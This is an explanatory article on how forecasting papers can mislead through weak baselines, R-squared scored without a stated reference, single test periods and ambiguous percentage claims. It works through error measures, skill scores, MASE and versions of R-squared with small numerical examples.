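# How Machine-Learning Forecasting Papers Mislead: Weak Baselines, R-squared Without a Reference, Single Test Periods and Percentage Claims

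## How a forecast is scored

Time series forecasting is the prediction of a quantity's future values, such as next week's electricity demand or next month's sales, mainly from its past values. Statisticians and econometricians developed most of the standard methods. Machine-learning researchers now propose many new ones, often neural networks. They usually support a new model by reporting its errors on data outside its training set, next to the errors of some competing forecast, the baseline. An invented abstract shows how such a result often looks:

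> We propose a deep neural network for forecasting electricity demand. Our model achieves an R-squared of 0.84 on the held-out year, 12% better than an LSTM.

Even if every number in the abstract is correct, a reader can't tell whether the network forecasts well. R-squared compares the network with a forecast that always gives the average demand, but the abstract omits both that forecast's error and the data behind the average. The only baseline is an LSTM (long short-term memory), an older type of neural network for sequences. A reader therefore can't tell whether repeating yesterday's demand would have done better, or whether the researchers tuned the LSTM as carefully as their own network. The abstract gives results for only one test period, the held-out year. It is also unclear whether the "12%" is a cut in the average error, a cut in the average squared error, or a difference between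 two R-squared values.

### The parts of an evaluation

A series is a list of observations in time order. The forecast origin is the last moment whose data the forecaster may use, and the horizon is how many steps ahead the forecast reaches. If the data are hourly, the origin is midnight at the end of Sunday and the horizon is 24, the forecaster must predict Monday's 24 values without using any data from Monday.

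Forecasters can easily get the origin wrong by accident. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) describes a "one-day-ahead" model whose inputs include summary statistics for the whole current day. Nobody can run it before midnight, so for staff who work from nine to five it is a same-day model. The horizon matters just as much. The most recent movements of the series may dominate a forecast one step ahead but be irrelevant 400 steps ahead, where trend and season may matter most. An error averaged over a long horizon therefore mixes different kinds of forecast.

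Researchers normally split the series, in time order, into training, validation and test data. They fit the model on the training data, use the validation data to choose settings such as the size of the network, and score the finished model on the test data. The "held-out year" in the invented abstract is test data. Forecasters call errors on the training data in-sample and errors on later data out-of-sample. An evaluation can use a single forecast origin or be repeated from successively later origins, which is called rolling-origin evaluation.

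### Measuring the error

In this invented example, a model forecasts a town's average electricity demand, in megawatts, for each of the four six-hour blocks of one test day. The error is the forecast minus the actual value.

| Block | Actual | Forecast | Error | Absolute error | Squared error | Absolute percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 10 | 12 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 20% |
| Morning | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
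| Afternoon | 40 | 36 | −4 | 4 | 16 | 10% |
| Evening | 30 | 32 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6.7% |
| Average | 25 | 25 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 9.2% |

The plain average of the errors is zero, because the afternoon's shortfall cancels the two overshoots. It measures bias, meaning a tendency to forecast too high or too low, and the model can have none of that while missing three blocks out of four. Measures of accuracy remove the sign first. Write $y_t$ for the actual value at time $t$, $\hat{y}_t$ for the forecast and $n$ for the number of forecasts. The mean absolute error (MAE) and mean squared error (MSE) are then

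$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} |y_t - \hat{y}_t|, \qquad \text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} (y_t - \hat{y}_t)^2 .$$

Here the MAE is 8/4 = 2 megawatts and the MSE is 24/4 = 6 squared megawatts. Squared megawatts are hard to picture, so many papers report the square root of the MSE, the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is about 2.4 megawatts.

Squaring gives large misses more weight. The afternoon accounts for half of the total absolute error but two thirds of the total squared error. *Error measures*, a chapter of an online textbook on demand forecasting, gives a more extreme example. Demand alternates between 10 and 12 for ten months and the forecast is always 11, so the MAE and the MSE are both 1. If demand in one month is 20 instead of 10, the MAE rises to 1.8 and the MSE to 9.

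The two measures also favour different forecasts. The mean of the possible outcomes has the lowest expected squared error, and the median has the lowest expected absolute error. The mean and median are equal for a symmetric distribution but can be far apart for a lopsided one. The same chapter gives the example of a slow-selling product whose demand follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model of random counts, with an average of 0.6 units per period. Its median demand is zero, so a shopkeeper who chose the method with the lowest expected MAE would forecast no sales in every period.

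The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each absolute error by the size of the actual value before averaging:

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100\%}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \left|\frac{y_t - \hat{y}_t}{y_t}\right| .$$

The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) in the table is 9.2%. Because it has no unit, researchers can average it over series of very different sizes. But a miss of 2 megawatts at night raises the MAPE twice as much as a miss of 4 megawatts in the afternoon, because night demand is low. The MAPE is undefined when an actual value is zero. It also requires a scale with a meaningful zero. *Forecast verification*, a reference site by meteorologists and their collaborators, gives the example of a 5 °C forecast for a day when the observed temperature was −1 °C. The error is 600% in Celsius and about 36% in Fahrenheit.

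Low values can also make MAPE favor forecasts that are too low, which *Error measures* illustrates with a fair die. The average roll is 3.5, and always forecasting 3.5 gives an expected MAPE of 71%, while always forecasting 2 gives 52%. The lower forecast scores better because overshooting a roll of one produces such a large percentage error.

### Three simple baselines

An MAE of 2 megawatts is not enough to judge a forecast, because demand may have been very easy to forecast that day. One way to check is to make a second forecast with almost no effort and score it on the same data. In this example, the training data are the two preceding days, with demand of 8, 20, 28 and 28 megawatts on the first and 12, 22, 34 and 32 on the second.

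The mean predictor forecasts the average of past values. Here it forecasts 23, the average of the eight training values, for every block. Some scores instead use the average of the test data, which is 25 here, but no forecaster could have known that number at the forecast origin.

The naive forecast repeats the last observed value, 32, for all four blocks, so it is a flat line. Some papers call it persistence, a random walk forecast or Repeat. If the forecaster instead moves the origin forward after each block, the naive forecast is updated to the latest observed value each time and follows the series one block late.

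The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from the same point in the previous season. The season here is a day, so it copies the second training day: 12, 22, 34, 32. For monthly data with a yearly season, the forecast for next January would be last January's value.

None of these baselines is inherently weak. *Low-hanging fruit*, another chapter of the same textbook, explains that each is the best possible forecast for some kind of series. The mean predictor is best when values scatter randomly around a fixed level, the naive forecast when each value is the previous one plus random noise, and the seasonal naive forecast when each value is last season's plus random noise.

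### The skill score

A skill score puts the model's error and the baseline's error into one number. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, defines it as the gain in accuracy over a reference forecast, as a share of the gain that a perfect forecast would achieve:

$$\text{skill} = \frac{A_{\text{model}} - A_{\text{baseline}}}{A_{\text{perfect}} - A_{\text{baseline}}} .$$

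$A$ can be any measure of accuracy. If it is an error measure such as the MAE or MSE, a perfect forecast scores zero and the formula shrinks to

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{error of the model}}{\text{error of the baseline}} .$$

A value of 1 means no error at all, 0 means no better than the baseline, and a negative value means worse. The model in the example has an MAE of 2 and an MSE of 6. Its skill depends heavily on the baseline:

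| Baseline | Baseline's MAE | Baseline's MSE | Model's skill on MAE | Model's skill on MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive forecast (32) | 11 | 174 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Mean of the training data (23) | 10 | 129 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Mean of the test data (25) | 10 | 125 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Seasonal naive forecast | 3 | 12 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

R-squared, in its most common form, is the squared-error skill in the third row. Its formula is

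$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (y_t - \hat{y}_t)^2}{\sum_t (y_t - \bar{y})^2},$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the average of the actual values under evaluation. Dividing both sums by $n$ turns the fraction into the model's MSE over the MSE of the test-data mean. The documentation of scikit-learn's *r2_score*, the R-squared function in a widely used machine-learning library, has a tiny example: if the actual values are 1, 2 and 3 and the forecast is always 2, the score is 0. (Another version of R-squared uses the training-data mean, and both versions can be negative.)

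So the model's R-squared is 0.95, close to the maximum of 1, but the seasonal naive forecast also scores high, at 1 − 12/125, or about 0.90. The 0.84 in the invented abstract could therefore be better or worse than the score from copying an earlier day.

Several other measures also compare a model's error with a baseline's. The relative MSE is the model's MSE divided by the baseline's, and skill is one minus that ratio. In an example from *Error measures*, a model with an MSE of 8 against a naive forecast with an MSE of 10 has a relative MSE of 0.8 and a skill of 0.2. Hewamalage and colleagues also list the root relative squared error, whose baseline is the mean of all the test data. For a single series it equals the square root of 1 − R-squared, so an R-squared of 0.84 corresponds to a root relative squared error of 0.4. A claim such as "12% better than an LSTM" may also be a skill score.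 If it means a 12% cut in error, the skill is 0.12 with the LSTM as baseline.

Current benchmarks use skill scores across many datasets. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) assembles 100 forecasting tasks and divides each model's error on each task by that of the seasonal naive forecast. The skill score is one minus the geometric mean of these ratios, so the seasonal naive forecast scores zero. With a geometric mean, halving the error on one task offsets doubling it on another. *t0* (2026) introduces a time series foundation model, a large model pretrained on many series and then applied to new ones with little or no further training. One version, t0-alpha, has a skill score of 42.2% on these tasks when it can use covariates (other variables that may help the forecast), so its typical error is about 58% of the seasonal naive forecast's.

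Skill scores also have weaknesses. Wheatcroft argues that noise in the observations usually makes a perfect score unattainable, so a skill of 0.5 does not mean that half of the achievable improvement remains. He also shows that the score is biased in small samples. If two forecasting systems are equally good and have independent, normally distributed errors, the expected squared-error skill of one over the other is −0.25 rather than zero with ten forecasts from each, and about −0.02 with a hundred.

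### MASE

The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) looks like another relative measure, but its denominator comes from different data. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed it as a standard measure because percentage and relative errors are so often infinite or undefined. A series that merely repeats a value can be enough to cause this: the naive forecast then has an error of zero, and the relative error has a zero in its denominator. Their remedy was to divide by the average error that the naive forecast would have made over the training data. In the seasonal version now common,

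$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\text{MAE of the model on the test data}}{\dfrac{1}{T-m}\displaystyle\sum_{t=m+1}^{T} |y_t - y_{t-m}|},$$

where $T$ is the number of training observations and $m$ the length of the season. Setting $m = 1$ gives the original, non-seasonal version.

In the example $m$ is 4. The second training day differs from the first by 4, 2, 6 and 4 megawatts, an average of 4, so the model's MASE is 2/4 = 0.5. On the test day the seasonal naive forecast had an MAE of 3, so the model cut that forecast's error by a third, not by half as its MASE might suggest. The seasonal naive forecast's own MASE is 3/4 = 0.75, which is below 1 because the test day resembled the day before it more closely than the two training days resembled each other. *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information* (2026) also distinguishes between using the seasonal naive forecast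 to set the scale from the training data and using it as a competitor on the test data, where its MASE need not be 1.

The non-seasonal version also divides by the average error of one-step forecasts, even though the test forecasts may reach much further ahead. In the example, the average one-step change in the training data is about 8.6 megawatts. The naive forecast from a fixed origin has a test MAE of 11, so its MASE is 1.28 even though the numerator and denominator use the same method. A MASE above 1 therefore does not show that a model was less accurate than the naive forecast. *Error measures* cites 1.38 for monthly, 1.43 for quarterly and 2.28 for yearly data as values that competitive methods can produce. Hewamalage and colleagues add that MASE values from datasets with different horizons are not comparable unless the denominator uses the same horizon as the forecasts.

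The denominator can also be unreliable when the training series is short. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) simulated series of 24 observations with a season of 12, which left only 12 differences to average. In one scenario, the standard deviation of the denominator across repeated simulations was a third of its mean, compared with 9% of the mean when there were 200 observations.

Some forecasters mistakenly compute the MASE denominator from the test data. According to *Error measures*, the result is still a defensible measure, but it is a relative MAE, not the MASE of the literature. A correctly calculated MASE can also yield a skill score. On a single series, every forecast's MASE has the same denominator, so dividing the model's MASE by the baseline's cancels it. Here, 0.5/0.75 is 0.67, so the skill is 0.33, the same as when calculated directly from the test-day errors.

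## What R-squared compares and why it can be negative

Despite its name, R-squared can be negative. Forecasting papers score a model on data from after the period it was fitted on, where R-squared has no lower limit. It can't fall below zero in the setting where most people first meet it, a regression scored on the same data used to fit its coefficients.

### The guarantee on training data

A linear regression forecasts with an intercept plus a weighted sum of predictors. Least squares picks the intercept and weights that give the smallest sum of squared errors on the training data. It could set every weight to zero and the intercept to the training average, which would give the mean predictor. Its sum of squared errors is therefore at most the mean predictor's, and R-squared on the training data is at least 0. Adding a predictor can never lower the training R-squared, even if it is a column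 of random numbers, because least squares can give it a weight of zero.

On the training data, R-squared also equals the squared correlation between the fitted and actual values, hence the name. *Designing for Prediction* (Tipton, 2026) points out that this equality does not hold in general. It follows from the least-squares equations, which make the training errors uncorrelated with the fitted values.

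Both results hold only when the model has an intercept and is evaluated on its training data. Without an intercept, the model can no longer predict the mean for every observation. On new data, the coefficients that best fit the training data may predict badly, while the test-data mean is by construction the constant with the lowest squared error on that data.

An unconstrained linear regression can have an R-squared far below zero on data later than its training data, but descriptions of R-squared often cover only the training case. Chicco, Warrens and Jurman (2021), in *The coefficient of determination R-squared is more informative than SMAPE, MAE, MAPE*, recommend it as the standard metric for regression in every scientific field. They write that a linear regression can have a negative R-squared only if its intercept or slope is constrained, which is correct for the training data but not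 for later data. They also argue that nothing is lost by treating 0 to 1 as the meaningful range, but a forecaster should respond very differently to a score of −0.02 than to a score of −8.

### Correlation, spread and bias

The test-mean R-squared splits into three parts, which show how a forecast can end up below zero. Over the $n$ test points, let $\bar{y}$ and $\bar{f}$ be the averages of the actual values and the forecasts, $s_y$ and $s_f$ their standard deviations (dividing by $n$), and $r$ the correlation between them. The mean squared error is the squared average error plus the variance of the errors:

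$$\text{MSE} = (\bar{f}-\bar{y})^2 + s_f^2 + s_y^2 - 2\,r\,s_f\,s_y .$$

The test-data mean has an MSE of exactly $s_y^2$. Dividing by that, subtracting from 1 and completing the square gives

$$R^2 = r^2 - \left(\frac{s_f}{s_y} - r\right)^2 - \left(\frac{\bar{f}-\bar{y}}{s_y}\right)^2 .$$

The first term is the squared correlation. The second penalizes wrong spread and is zero when $s_f = r\,s_y$, so a forecast that correlates imperfectly with the outcome should vary less than the outcome does. The third penalizes bias. In the town's electricity example, R-squared is 0.969 − 0.017 − 0 = 0.952, as in the earlier table.

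Suppose a forecast has a correlation of 0.8 with the actual values and the same standard deviation, but is too high by one standard deviation on average. The squared correlation is 0.64, and

$$R^2 = 0.64 - (1-0.8)^2 - 1^2 = 0.64 - 0.04 - 1 = -0.40 .$$

This forecast follows the ups and downs well, but its squared error is larger than that of a flat line at the test average. Without the bias, it would score 0.60. Correcting the spread to 0.8 of the actual standard deviation while leaving the bias would raise the score only to −0.36.

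A forecast can also be exactly backwards, as in an example from the scikit-learn documentation with forecasts of 3, 2 and 1 for actual values of 1, 2 and 3. The correlation is −1, so its square is 1, but the spread penalty is $(1-(-1))^2 = 4$, which makes R-squared 1 − 4 = −3.

### The versions in use

Papers use the name R-squared for at least five scores. Four are squared-error skill scores that differ only in the reference forecast, and the fifth is the squared correlation. This table applies all five to the four-block test day from the previous section.

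| Version | Could the forecaster know the reference in advance? | Model | Seasonal naive | Training mean (23) | Naive (32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test mean (25) | No | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.03 | −0.39 |
| Training mean (23) | Yes | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0 | −0.35 |
| Expanding historical mean | Yes, one block ahead | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.09 | −0.23 |
| Zero | Yes | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Squared correlation | No reference | 0.97 | 0.94 | Undefined | Undefined |

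The naive forecast scores anywhere from −0.39 to 0.77 on the same four numbers. The first two rows are always related by an identity:

$$\sum_t (y_t - \bar{y}_{\text{train}})^2 = \sum_t (y_t - \bar{y}_{\text{test}})^2 + n\,(\bar{y}_{\text{test}} - \bar{y}_{\text{train}})^2 .$$

The cross term drops out because deviations from the test mean sum to zero. In the example, 516 = 500 + 4 × 2². The denominator of the training-mean version is never smaller, so that version gives the same forecasts an equal or higher score. A model that outputs the training mean scores 0 on that version and −16/500, or about −0.03, on the test-mean version.

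The gap becomes large when the level of the series moves. Minimize Regret's *R-squared as Forecast Evaluation Metric* tests forecasts on the last twelve months of a well-known airline passenger series. With the test mean as the reference, the training mean scores −8.24 and the seasonal naive forecast scores 0.54. A flat forecast has no spread, so its score is minus the squared bias term. A score of −8.24 therefore means the training mean missed the test average by about 2.9 test standard deviations. With the training mean as the reference, the seasonal naive forecast would score 1 − 0.46/9.24, or 0.95.

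The post defends the test-mean version for forecasting on the grounds that a reference calculated from future values is hard to beat. That is true when the level of a series moves, but much less so when the series is strongly seasonal, where the post suggests using the seasonal naive forecast as the reference.

Some papers state which mean they use. *Global Persistence, Local Residual Structure* (2026), which forecasts a panel of investment series, computes R-squared against each series' own test-year mean, an average of only four quarterly values. It reports a gain in R-squared of 0.047 with this mean and 0.067 with the training mean, and attributes the difference to the denominator. But the identity implies that in any one test year the denominator is at least as large with the training mean, so switching to that mean cannot increase a gain. The average gain over the ten test years could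 still rise if the switch gave less weight to years in which the new model did worse. Otherwise, the two calculations must differ in something besides the mean.

Studies of stock returns usually use the expanding historical mean as the reference. This is the average of all returns up to the forecast origin, updated as the origin moves forward. Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample*, compared forecasting variables with it, and *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) interprets a positive score as a lower squared error than the historical mean would have had. An investor could have used this mean when the forecast was made. In the small example above, updating the mean happened to make it less accurate than the fixed training mean.

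Some financial work uses zero as the reference. Jane Street, a trading firm, scored its forecasting competition, which ended in 2025, with a weighted R-squared whose denominator is the weighted sum of the squared actual values. Since expected returns over short periods are close to zero, a forecast of zero is hard to beat. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025) prefers zero because an estimated historical mean is noisy, and it ranks its models in broadly the same order with either reference. Zero would make no sense as the reference for electricity demand. By the identity above, replacing the training mean with zero raises the denominator from 500 to 3,000, and even a constant forecast of 32 megawatts then appears to explain most of the variation.

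On a single test set, the first four versions rank models identically, because the denominator is the same for every model. The squared correlation can rank them differently, because it ignores bias and spread. It is also never negative. It would rank the forecast above, with a correlation of 0.8 and a large bias, ahead of an unbiased forecast with a correlation of 0.7 and the right spread, whose R-squared is 0.49.

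### What the software computes

Two researchers using standard software can unknowingly report different versions of R-squared for the same forecasts. In Python, scikit-learn's *r2_score* uses the mean of the actual values it is given, so on test data it returns the test-mean version. In R, the widely used package caret returns the squared correlation under the label "Rsquared", as the source code in Kuhn and Mayer's *R/postResample.R* shows. The biased forecast with a correlation of 0.8 would score −0.40 in scikit-learn and 0.64 in caret.

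In 2007, a user asked the R mailing list why a model that explained 67.52% of the variation according to R's regression function had a very different R-squared in caret on the same data. Kuhn (2007), in *postResample R² and lm() R²*, replied that several formulas exist, that caret squared the correlation, and that its next version would offer a choice. caret's *defaultSummary* documentation now describes both a "corr" and a "traditional" formula, but RDocumentation lists "corr" as the default of the package's separate *R2* function. The newer R package yardstick has a function for each formula. Its *R squared* page describes *rsq*, which uses the correlation, and refers readers to *rsq_trad* for the traditional measure.

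Software treats constant forecasts and constant series as special cases. caret's code returns a missing value if all the forecasts are equal, so the mean predictor has no score and can't appear in the comparison. In scikit-learn, the problem arises when the actual values are constant, because the denominator is then zero. By default it returns 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for any others, however small the error. These substitute values keep an automated search for settings from failing, but they can also end up in a published average.

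### A comparison of two fitted models

A score on one test set also depends on which observations happen to be in the training and test sets. Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023), in *The out-of-sample R²*, define the quantity that such a score estimates. They compare a null model, which learns only the average outcome, with a full model, which also uses the predictors. Both learn from a training set of $n$ observations. The out-of-sample R-squared is one minus the ratio of the full model's expected squared error on a new observation to the null model's, where both errors are also averaged over possible training sets. It therefore describes a method trained on $n$ observations, and it changes with $n$.

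The null model's expected error has a simple formula if the observations are independent draws from one population. A new observation differs from the true mean with variance $\text{Var}(Y)$. The training average also misses the true mean, with variance $\text{Var}(Y)/n$. The two deviations are independent, so their variances add:

$$\text{expected squared error of the null model} = \frac{n+1}{n}\,\text{Var}(Y).$$

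The correction adds 5% to the variance with 20 observations and 0.1% with 1,000. It accounts only for the error in estimating a stable mean. In the airline series the mean itself had moved, and a correction this small could not account for that.

Hawinkel and colleagues estimate the full model's error by cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, ten parts called folds, hold out each fold in turn, and predict it with a model fitted to the other nine. R-squared can then be calculated in two ways. Pooling adds up the squared errors from all folds and calculates one R-squared from the totals. Averaging calculates an R-squared for each fold and takes the mean.

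They compared the two in simulations where they could closely approximate the true value. In the simpler case, they generated 1,000 datasets for each combination of sample size, from 20 to 100, and strength of a single predictor. Pooling gave unbiased estimates that varied little. Averaging with a null model from the training folds gave estimates that were biased downwards when the predictor was weak. Averaging with each held-out fold's own mean gave highly variable estimates that were far too low in small samples, and some of the bias remained at 100 observations. The cause is the small number of values in each fold. With 20 observations and ten folds, each fold holds two values, and if they are nearly equal, the denominator is close to zero and that fold's R-squared is hugely negative.

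Their second contribution is a standard error. R-squared is a ratio of two estimates, and both are uncertain. Writing $\widehat{MSE}$ for the full model's estimated error and $\widehat{MST}$ for the null model's, the approximation is

$$\text{Var}(\hat{R}^2) \approx \frac{\text{Var}(\widehat{MSE}) + (1-R^2)^2\,\text{Var}(\widehat{MST}) - 2(1-R^2)\,\text{Cov}(\widehat{MSE},\widehat{MST})}{MST^2}.$$

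The covariance matters because the same outcomes enter both estimates. Hawinkel and colleagues resample the data to estimate the correlation used to calculate it. In the simulations with one predictor, the standard errors were mostly somewhat too large, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. With 1,000 candidate predictors and at most 100 observations, the intervals were much wider.

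Confidence intervals for R-squared can be wide. Hawinkel and colleagues predicted traits of 62 rapeseed plants from the activity of 5,000 genes. R-squared was 0.72 for leaf width, with a 95% interval from 0.58 to 0.86, and 0.42 for the number of seeds, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.82. The difference between the two was not statistically significant. Most papers would report only the R-squared values, without the intervals. For two models of the same outcome, Hawinkel and colleagues recommend comparing the mean squared errors directly, which avoids the uncertainty of a ratio. These methods assume independent observations, but successive values in a time series usually are not independent. A forecaster can keep the definition of R-squared and the pooling, but needs a standard error that allows for correlated errors.

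### What useless predictors score

If the predictors contain no information, the expected out-of-sample R-squared is slightly below zero. Suppose the outcome is noise with variance $\sigma^2$ around a fixed mean, and a regression has an intercept and $p$ useless predictors. Each estimated coefficient fits some of the noise in the training data and adds about $\sigma^2/n$ to the expected squared error on a new case, as long as $n$ is much larger than $p$. The regression has $p+1$ coefficients and the null model has one, so

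$$R^2 \approx 1 - \frac{1 + (p+1)/n}{1 + 1/n} = -\frac{p}{n+1} \approx -\frac{p}{n}.$$

Ten useless predictors and 1,000 observations give an R-squared of about −0.01, so an R-squared of exactly zero is slightly better than useless predictors would produce. Hawinkel and colleagues point out that this affects significance tests. A common test shuffles the outcomes many times and refits the model each time to see how well it does when the predictors can't help. This tests whether the predictors carry any information, and the R-squared expected if they don't is somewhere below zero. Beating the mean is a stricter standard, because it requires an R-squared above zero.

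Tipton's formulas extend this to predictors with some real information, so that a researcher can work out before collecting any outcomes what R-squared to expect. They apply to leave-one-out cross-validation, in which a model fitted to all the other observations predicts each one in turn. Let $\rho^2$ be the share of the variance that the predictors would explain with unlimited data. For least squares,

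$$E[R^2] \approx \frac{n\psi - 1}{n-1}, \qquad \psi = \rho^2 - \frac{(1-\rho^2)(p+1)}{(n-p-1)\,D^*}.$$

The factor $D^*$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the predictors. It equals 1 when all observations have the same influence on their own fitted values, and it falls when a few have extreme predictor values. With ten predictors and $D^* = 1$, the formula gives:

| Observations | Expected R², useless predictors | Expected R², predictors that truly explain 20% |
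|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.31 | −0.05 |
| 100 | −0.13 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | −0.01 | 0.19 |

For useless predictors and large $n$, the formula approaches $-(p+2)/n$ instead of $-p/n$. The extra $-2/n$ arises because the denominator uses the mean of all the observations, including the one held out. With this denominator, even predicting each observation with the average of the others scores about $-2/n$. The $p$ predictors themselves still lower the score by about $p/n$.

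The last column of the table shows that a negative score does not prove that the predictors are worthless. With 50 observations, errors in the coefficients lower the score by more than a true R-squared of 20% raises it. Clark and McCracken (2009), in *In-Sample Tests of Predictive Ability*, studied the same effect in economic forecasting.

Setting the expected R-squared to zero gives the break-even value of $\rho^2$:

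$$\rho^2_{\min} = \frac{1}{n} + \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\frac{p+1}{(p+1)+(n-p-1)\,D^*}.$$

For 100 observations, ten predictors and $D^* = 1$, the predictors must truly explain about 12% of the variance for least squares to predict as well as the mean. At that point, least squares will beat the mean in only about half of samples.

Tipton applied the formulas to data on 620 smartphone users, with sociability as the outcome. With the first 100 behavioral predictors, many of them very skewed, $D^*$ was 0.35 and the break-even value was 0.36. Her 95% interval for the share that these predictors really explain was 0.07 to 0.20, which is below the break-even value, so least squares had no prospect of beating the mean. Its R-squared was −0.17, although its predictions had a correlation of 0.24 with the outcomes. The decomposition shows how both can be true, since the squared correlation is only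 0.06 and the predictions varied far too much. Ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients towards zero, had an R-squared of 0.08 with the same predictors.

In simulations of 1,360 least-squares settings, the formula's median error for R-squared was 0.029 with 30 observations and 0.001 with 600, when there were at most half as many coefficients as observations. The formulas, like the work of Hawinkel and colleagues, assume independent observations. Tipton credits Zevallos and Rubesam (2026) with the equivalent for forecasts made in time order, where the researcher refits the model on a rolling or expanding window.

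### Pooling series with different averages

A paper that forecasts many series often reports one R-squared for all of them together. If the series have different averages, that number can be high even when the forecast has no skill on any of them.

In *Measuring forecast skill*, Hamill and Juras (2006) use an imaginary planet with two small islands to explain the problem. Temperatures on each island are random, with an average of $+\alpha$ on the first, $-\alpha$ on the second, and a standard deviation of 1 on both. They made "forecasts" by drawing random temperatures from each island's own distribution, 40,000 days per island, and scored them on whether the temperature was above zero. Three standard scores for yes-or-no events should all have been zero. When Hamill and Juras combined the islands in the usual way, all three were positive and rose as the islands' averages moved apart.

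The same happens with R-squared. Across both islands the average temperature is 0 and the variance is $1+\alpha^2$. A forecaster who always gives each island's own average has an MSE of 1, and therefore a pooled R-squared of

$$1 - \frac{1}{1+\alpha^2} = \frac{\alpha^2}{1+\alpha^2}.$$

With $\alpha = 3$, that score is 0.90 for the two islands together, although it is 0 on each island alone. The random draws have an MSE of 2, which gives an R-squared of −1 on each island and 0.80 for the two together. Random draws therefore reach the R-squared of 0.8 that Chicco and colleagues say clearly indicates a very good model, whatever the distribution of the data.

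The pooled score is arithmetically correct, but a forecaster can raise it by knowing which island is warmer. That knowledge could be valuable if it were new, but in most forecasting problems each series' average is easy to calculate from its past values.

Hydrologists have found the same effect when they divide a dataset into parts. The Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, their standard measure of a river-flow model, has the same formula as the test-mean R-squared. Klotz, Gauch and colleagues (2024) showed in *The divide and measure nonconformity* that the overall score can be higher than the score for every part, because the overall denominator also includes the differences between the parts' averages. The parts can be periods of a single series, so a model can also have a high R-squared on a series that wanders between high and low levels, even if it has little skill within any short period.

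*A Three-Variable Benchmark for Post-GFC Covered Interest Parity Deviations* (2026) reports both kinds of score. For many combinations of currency and loan length, it forecasts the gap between the cost of borrowing dollars directly and the cost of borrowing another currency and swapping it into dollars. The pooled R-squared over 2011–2025 is 0.503. The median R-squared of the individual combinations, calculated for each year and then averaged over the years, is 0.261. A likely reason for the difference is that the two scores compare the forecasts with different averages, though a median also weights the combinations differently. The paper concludes that its model is a compact summary rather than a complete forecasting model for each combination.

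Hamill and Juras recommend scoring each group separately, and they give two ways to combine the results when a single number is necessary. The first is a weighted average of the groups' skill scores. With R-squared, this average has the same weakness that Hawinkel and colleagues found in averaging over folds, because a series that barely moves during the test period can have a huge negative score. The second keeps a separate reference for each group but divides only once, taking the total forecast error over the total reference error. *Global Persistence, Local Residual Structure* uses the second method, with each series' own mean as its reference.

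Scikit-learn's *r2_score* can compute all three numbers. If a researcher joins all the series into one list, it returns the pooled value, which is 0.90 for the forecaster who knows only the islands' averages. If each series is a separate output, it returns the plain average of the separate scores by default, and the "variance_weighted" option gives the same result as adding up the errors first. Both are 0 in the island example.

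## Choosing a baseline that fits the series

A positive R-squared means that a model beat the mean of the series. On many series this is very easy, because copying the last value is enough. How easy depends on how closely each value resembles the one before it and on how far ahead the forecast is.

### Three forecasts of a persistent series

Suppose a series moves around a fixed mean $\mu$. Each value keeps a fraction $\phi$ of the previous value's distance from the mean, and new noise arrives at every step:

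$$y_t - \mu = \phi\,(y_{t-1} - \mu) + \varepsilon_t, \qquad 0 < \phi < 1.$$

The noise terms are independent, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Such a series is stationary, meaning its average and variability don't change over time. If its variance is $V$, then $V = \phi^2 V + \sigma^2$, so $V = \sigma^2/(1-\phi^2)$.

Applying the equation $h$ times gives

$$y_{t+h} - \mu = \phi^h\,(y_t - \mu) + \text{later noise}.$$

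The first term on the right has variance $\phi^{2h}V$. The later noise is independent of it and must supply the rest of the variance, $(1-\phi^{2h})V$. Three forecasts made at time $t$ then have these expected squared errors:

- The mean predictor forecasts $\mu$ and has an error of $V$.
- The best possible forecast is $\mu + \phi^h(y_t-\mu)$. It misses only the later noise, so its error is $(1-\phi^{2h})V$.
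- The naive forecast is $y_t$. It misses the later noise and also the expected move back towards the mean, so its error is $(1-\phi^{2h})V + (1-\phi^h)^2V = 2(1-\phi^h)V$.

On a long test set, the mean predictor therefore has an R-squared of 0, the best forecast $\phi^{2h}$ and the naive forecast $2\phi^h - 1$. With $\phi = 0.95$:

| Steps ahead | R², naive forecast | R², best possible forecast | Cut in squared error, best against naive |
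|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.9025 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 20% |
| 13 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 24% |
| 14 | −0.02 | 0.24 | 26% |
| 30 | −0.57 | 0.05 | 39% |

For predictions one step ahead, the naive forecast, which copies the last value, has an R-squared of 0.90 on this series. A perfect model of the series would raise that to only 0.9025, reducing squared error by 2.5% and RMSE by 1.3%. A neural network with an R-squared of 0.88 would look impressive compared with predicting the mean, but its squared error would be 20% higher than the naive forecast's.

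The naive forecast becomes worse than the mean once $\phi^h$ falls below one half, which happens here at 14 steps. By then the last value is only weakly correlated with the outcome, but the naive forecast still varies as much as the series does, so the spread penalty in R-squared outweighs the correlation. With $\phi = 0.8$ the mean is better from 4 steps ahead, and with $\phi = 0.99$ only from 69. If $\phi$ is below one half, the mean is better even one step ahead.

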